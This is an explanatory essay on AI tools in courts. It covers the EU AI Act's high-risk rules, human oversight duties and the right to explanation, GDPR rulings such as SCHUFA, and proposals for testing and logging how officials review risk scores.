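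Ignoring sympathy may also not always be an advantage. It should be one in an appeal about a point of law, but under sentencing rules, judges often have to consider remorse, hardship and family circumstances. A system that is excellent at deciding such appeals might be poor at sentencing, and the experiments tested only something close to deciding appeals.

Courts are mostly considering a different arrangement, in which a model drafts and a judge corrects. Neither experiment measured how well judges correct drafts. A useful test would give judges drafts with planted errors in citations and facts, and count how many they found under a normal workload. The Dane County trial similarly did not measure how well judges catch errors in risk scores.

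### Faster justice and human judgment

The best argument for wider use is court delay, which can keep a defendant in jail before trial. The R Street Institute reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year. At the Stanford conference, panelists described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. Shlomo Klapper told the same audience that eight in ten state court hearings are delayed, though he founded Learned Hand, which sells AI tools to courts. Los Angeles County's court is testing Learned Hand's product as a kind of AI law clerk.

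Some uses bring a clear benefit at little risk. People without lawyers filed 49% of last year's appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and many wrote them by hand. The court now uses AI to convert the handwritten appeals into typed text. A mistake could distort someone's argument, but a clerk can compare the typed version with the original. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, uses AI to summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings. A bad question does little damage because the lawyers can answer it in court, but an incomplete summary is riskier because it may leave out testimony that would have changed the judge's mind.

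The time a court saves by using generative AI to draft rulings depends on how much time it spends checking them. Suppose an order takes a clerk six hours to write, while a generated draft takes a few minutes to produce and two hours to check properly. The court saves about four hours. A clerk who skips the check saves nearly six, so a heavy workload is a reason both to use the tool and to neglect the review. Courts that adopt such tools for speed should therefore subtract the checking time when they estimate the savings.

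The argument for reserving decisions to people is stronger if it does not depend on the errors AI makes now. Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, has said that a model given the country's law reports could, now or within two years, approach or surpass an individual judge's predictive power. The law professor Lyria Bennett Moses answers that a judge's job is to exercise judgment, which is different from predicting a result or producing text that looks like a ruling. Most of the people and organisations the Victorian Law Reform Commission consulted thought their ethical objections would still hold if the technology improved.

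Some of these objections are more convincing than others. Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes, who study courts and technology, emphasise the unconscious side of human reasoning, which they think an AI judge is unlikely to reproduce. But stereotypes also influence decisions through unconscious reasoning, so losing some of it might be an improvement. The commission also worries that AI would repeat old rulings when the law ought to change. Posner and Saran's results give this concern some support, though a judge can make the same mistake, and a model can be asked to argue for a new rule.

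The concern about independence is harder to address with better software. If many judges relied on one company's model, a change the company made for commercial reasons could shift thousands of decisions at once, and no party could ask the company to justify the change in court. Judges would have less reason to disagree with a more accurate model, so this influence would be harder to notice. A public body could test each new version before courts used it, but somebody would still need the power to reject a version.

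Consent could justify letting AI decide some cases. The American Arbitration Association runs an AI arbitrator for construction disputes, trained on more than 1,500 past decisions, and uses it only when the parties choose it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission says courts may one day consider AI-assisted resolution for small claims, if the problems of error, bias and secrecy have been dealt with. In a dispute over a $300 washing machine, many people might prefer a decision tomorrow to a hearing in eight months. If they lose, they should be able to have a judge hear the case afresh and decide it before seeing the software's answer. But a defendant facing prison is hardly free to refuse the faster option if the alternative is waiting months in jail for a human judge.

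## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

Most court rules on generative AI tell judges to keep control of their decisions. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also puts duties on the companies that build the tools. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems closely and leaves most others largely alone. Its duties fall on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, such as courts or police forces, which use it. Most of the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

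### Which tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include remote biometric identification, several kinds of police work, and helping a judicial authority to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot escape it, and the oversight duty that comes with it, simply by having a person approve the output.

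A listed system is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A system is never exempt if it does profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate people or predict their behaviour. The table applies these rules to some common tools, using the draft guidelines and two of the European Commission's online collections of examples, *Law Enforcement* and *Biometrics*.

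| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending score for a criminal court | High-risk | It profiles people, so no exemption applies |
| Program that drafts a judgment from the case file | High-risk | It interprets the facts and applies the law |
| Search for the face of a burglar on a security camera | High-risk | It identifies someone remotely |
| Roadside check of a fingerprint against the one on the person's ID card | Not high-risk | It verifies one claimed identity |
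| Program that sorts old convictions and probation reports into a file | Exempt | The task is preparatory |
| Proofreading of a finished judgment | Exempt | It improves completed human work |
| Transcription of a hearing | Not high-risk | It does not analyse the testimony |
| Enhancement of a blurred image, or matching of marks on a bullet | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate the reliability of evidence |

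Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. This is reasonable because one-to-one verification makes only a single comparison. But the Commission also excludes a camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance, on the grounds that identification isn't "remote" when visitors step in front of the camera. The risk of error still depends on the number of comparisons, whether or not visitors walk up to the camera. If the program compares each of 30,000 visitors with 500 banned people, and wrongly matches strangers once in a million comparisons, it will produce about 15 false alerts per event.

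Some of the Act's other boundaries are hard to justify. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, yet it treats transcription as clerical. A program may be high-risk if it is sold to court-appointed experts, but it falls outside the category for courts if it is sold to experts hired by the parties. The Act also covers only AI, which it defines partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output. An accounting system like Horizon would not qualify as AI, and a checklist like the PSA, which adds up fixed weights, might not either.

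### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must enable the overseer, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
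- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

In court, the power to disregard a system's output matters more than the stop button. A stop button suits a camera network that runs all day, but it does little for a judge who has already read a defendant's risk score. Article 15 helps judges decide when to disregard a score by requiring providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The judge in *Loomis* had no such figure. Even with one, an average might hide poor results for defendants like the one in court.

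The Act is one of the few laws to name a psychological bias, automation bias, but it requires only awareness of it. An on-screen warning might be enough to comply, even though a tired official can read it and still accept a bad score. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A regulator can therefore check fairly easily that a reject button exists, but will find it harder to check whether people use it when they should.

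For remote biometric identification, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose a search returns ten wrong candidates and each reviewer would accept half of them. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would accept only two or three of the same candidates, but if the same resemblance misled them both, they would accept the same five and the second reviewer would catch none of the first's mistakes. The rule would work better if one reviewer had to look for evidence other than the face.

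The second reviewer is not required in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception may matter more than the rule, because a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or detention.

### What deployers must do

A well-designed tool is of little use if the person overseeing it lacks the time or power to reject its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, although separate rules apply to police.

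Under Article 26, police who search recorded images for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation within 48 hours, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. That exception appears to cover the search in *Osorio*, where a detective had bank footage of an unknown man.

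Police also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects based solely on the search result. The American judge's ruling in that case was similar, and both leave open whether a brief human check is enough, since a detective who glances at the two photographs can claim that the decision no longer rests on software alone. Police must also record every search in the police file, which would make it harder for searches to disappear. But Article 26 guarantees only regulators access to that record, so defendants still depend on national disclosure rules.

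### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain a decision based on the system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

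This right applies even if a human made the decision, which makes it useful in courts, where a person nearly always signs the decision. It does not expressly cover the tool's error rate, test results or code. National and EU law can restrict it, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because data-protection law already provides a similar right. That is probably true for a refused loan, but less so in criminal justice, where the main data-protection law mostly does not apply.

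### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed them by adopting amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
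| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Classification, oversight and deployer duties for Annex III systems (Articles 6, 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older, unchanged systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The EU's main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the required standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The delay is easier to defend than the treatment of older systems. If a company sells the first copy of a tool that predicts reoffending in November 2027, a court can buy another copy in 2029 and need not comply until August 2030, as long as the design stays the same.

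The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. Austria's social affairs ministry had already told consumers that this right would start on 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). People may not be able to do much with it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027. Deployers can also argue from the provision on older systems that they owe no explanation for now.

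Under the new wording, organisations must take measures to support staff knowledge, but the European Union has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it in any individual. Until Article 26 applies, a court could meet this duty with a short course that left its staff unable to interpret a score.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

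Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid the word "solely" just by having an employee approve every output. The decision still counts as automated if the employee has no actual influence on it, and a reviewer is expected to have the authority and competence to change the result.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice closed off another way to avoid explaining an automated decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her a general outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender had received only the score, so it could not have explained the calculation. If SCHUFA's arguments had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score that led to the refusal.

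The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The ruling does not specify how independent of the score a lender must be to fall outside this rule. A lender that departs from one score in a hundred probably still draws strongly on them. It is much less clear whether a lender that departs from one in four does, which is roughly the rate at which commissioners in Dane County rejected the PSA's recommendations.

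### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness too low. The GDPR entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice ruled that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand.

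A complex formula would not meet this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might write that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then check the date, and her lawyer could ask why the length of her stay mattered so much. Most people would find this much more useful than source code, although it would not reveal a fault in the program.

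The company also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a business making this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law cannot rule out access in every trade-secret case. In *Loomis*, by contrast, Northpointe withheld its weights from both the judge and the defendant.

### An official who approves every score

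An invented parole case shows how these laws fit together. A company sells a prison authority a program that scores prisoners from 1 to 10 and recommends refusing parole at 7 or above. An official named Keller reviews each recommendation and signs the decision. Last year she signed 1,000 decisions and followed the program's recommendation every time. In one of them, she refused parole to a prisoner named Novak, who had a score of 8.

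Under the AI Act, the program counts as high-risk despite Keller's signature. Once the duties apply, the company must tell her what the program cannot do and let her reject its output. The prison authority must give her training and real authority. If her manager demands a written justification for every rejection but none for an approval, her authority is weak even though the program lets her reject its output.

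The Law Enforcement Directive governs Novak's case, because the GDPR excludes criminal justice authorities' handling of crimes and sentences. Article 11 of the Directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and permits them only if a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The authority would answer that Keller made the decision. Her perfect record of agreement is a reason for suspicion, though she might have reached many of the same conclusions from the files alone. Evidence that she spent two minutes on each file, or never opened most of them, would be more convincing.

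Novak could also argue from *SCHUFA* that the score was the real decision. The argument is strong because the directive uses similar wording and the risk of a gap in protection is the same. But the court was interpreting the GDPR in a credit dispute, so another court would have to extend the ruling.

Article 86 could help him more. A proper answer would tell him that the score was decisive, that two convictions raised it from 5 to 8, and that Keller had found no reason to depart from it. An explanation that "the official considered all relevant circumstances" would fall short because it would not describe the program's role. With a proper answer, he could prove the mistake if one of those convictions belonged to someone else. To show that the program gave old convictions too much weight, he would need test results that Article 86 does not clearly entitle him to.

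### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on oversight that people mostly cannot provide, because experiments show that they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality or tell which of its outputs are wrong.

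If that is right, oversight rules can do harm. An agency can defend a doubtful tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and lawmakers may approve a use they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the vendor can blame the official for missing the mistake. If Novak's score included another man's conviction, Keller could be blamed because she signed the decision, even though the company built the program and her employer gave her 1,000 files.

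Green's criticism fits Article 22 of the GDPR well, because human involvement can take a decision outside the rule. It fits the AI Act less well, because human approval does not change a tool's classification and the provider must meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and testing. But providers of most high-risk justice tools assess their own compliance. The European Union notes that, among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently require an assessment by an outside body. A company selling a reoffending score can therefore certify its own compliance and leave the remaining checks to the official who uses the score.

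The evidence on people is also less bleak than Green's argument suggests. In Dane County, commissioners' decisions led to less unnecessary cash bail than the score alone would have, so removing them would have made some decisions worse. Green does not propose removing people. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that evidence and approve or reject the tool.

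### Are judges suited to the job?

A court might assign oversight to the judges who use its AI tools. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines having judges review each output and decide whether to follow it, and concludes that oversight is too big a task for them alone. The paper proposes a different way to involve judges that would still satisfy the Act.

There are good reasons for this conclusion. Judges are used to testing evidence and giving reasons, and have the authority to reject a score. But a judge sees one case at a time, and many mistakes become visible only across hundreds of cases. A judge who receives 200 scores a year could not reliably tell whether 5% or 10% were wrong, even if the correct answers eventually became known. Banks also considers the problem of selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it confirms what one already believes. A judge who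 trusts high scores for young men and doubts them for older women would regularly override the tool, but those overrides would make the results less fair.

Judges could still decide what must be proven about a tool before a court buys it, and could review its mistakes together afterwards. Statisticians would look for patterns across cases, and each judge would remain responsible for the decision in their own case.

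### Testing, training and logs

Green's main demand, evidence before use, is practical. Before the prison authority adopts the program, it could give Keller 200 old files, including 20 in which testers have attached the wrong person's convictions. Suppose she notices 3 of the 20. At that rate, if 50 of her 1,000 real cases had similar mistakes, she would catch seven or eight and miss about 42. The authority could then give her more time, have a clerk check the convictions first, or decide not to buy the program.

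Article 27 of the Act comes close to requiring such a test. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe their arrangements for human oversight. But they don't have to show that the arrangements work, and the public has no vote on the result. This duty too will apply to Annex III systems only from December 2027.

Training Keller with a lecture on automation bias would help less than showing her the 17 errors she missed. A second test with new files would show whether the training had helped. It should also count the correct scores she rejected, because an official who rejects every score will catch every error.

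Logs would help find problems that no test anticipated. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and for remote biometric identification the log must name the people who verified a match. The Act does not clearly require anyone to record why they accepted or rejected an output. A useful log would include those reasons, along with the official's view before seeing the score. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, since an appeal can take years and the Horizon convictions took much longer to overturn.

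Logs that show how often each judge overrides a score could threaten judicial independence, because a court administrator could use them to put pressure on the judges who override most. A court could reduce this risk by letting a committee of judges study the overrides with names removed, and by keeping the figures out of promotion decisions.
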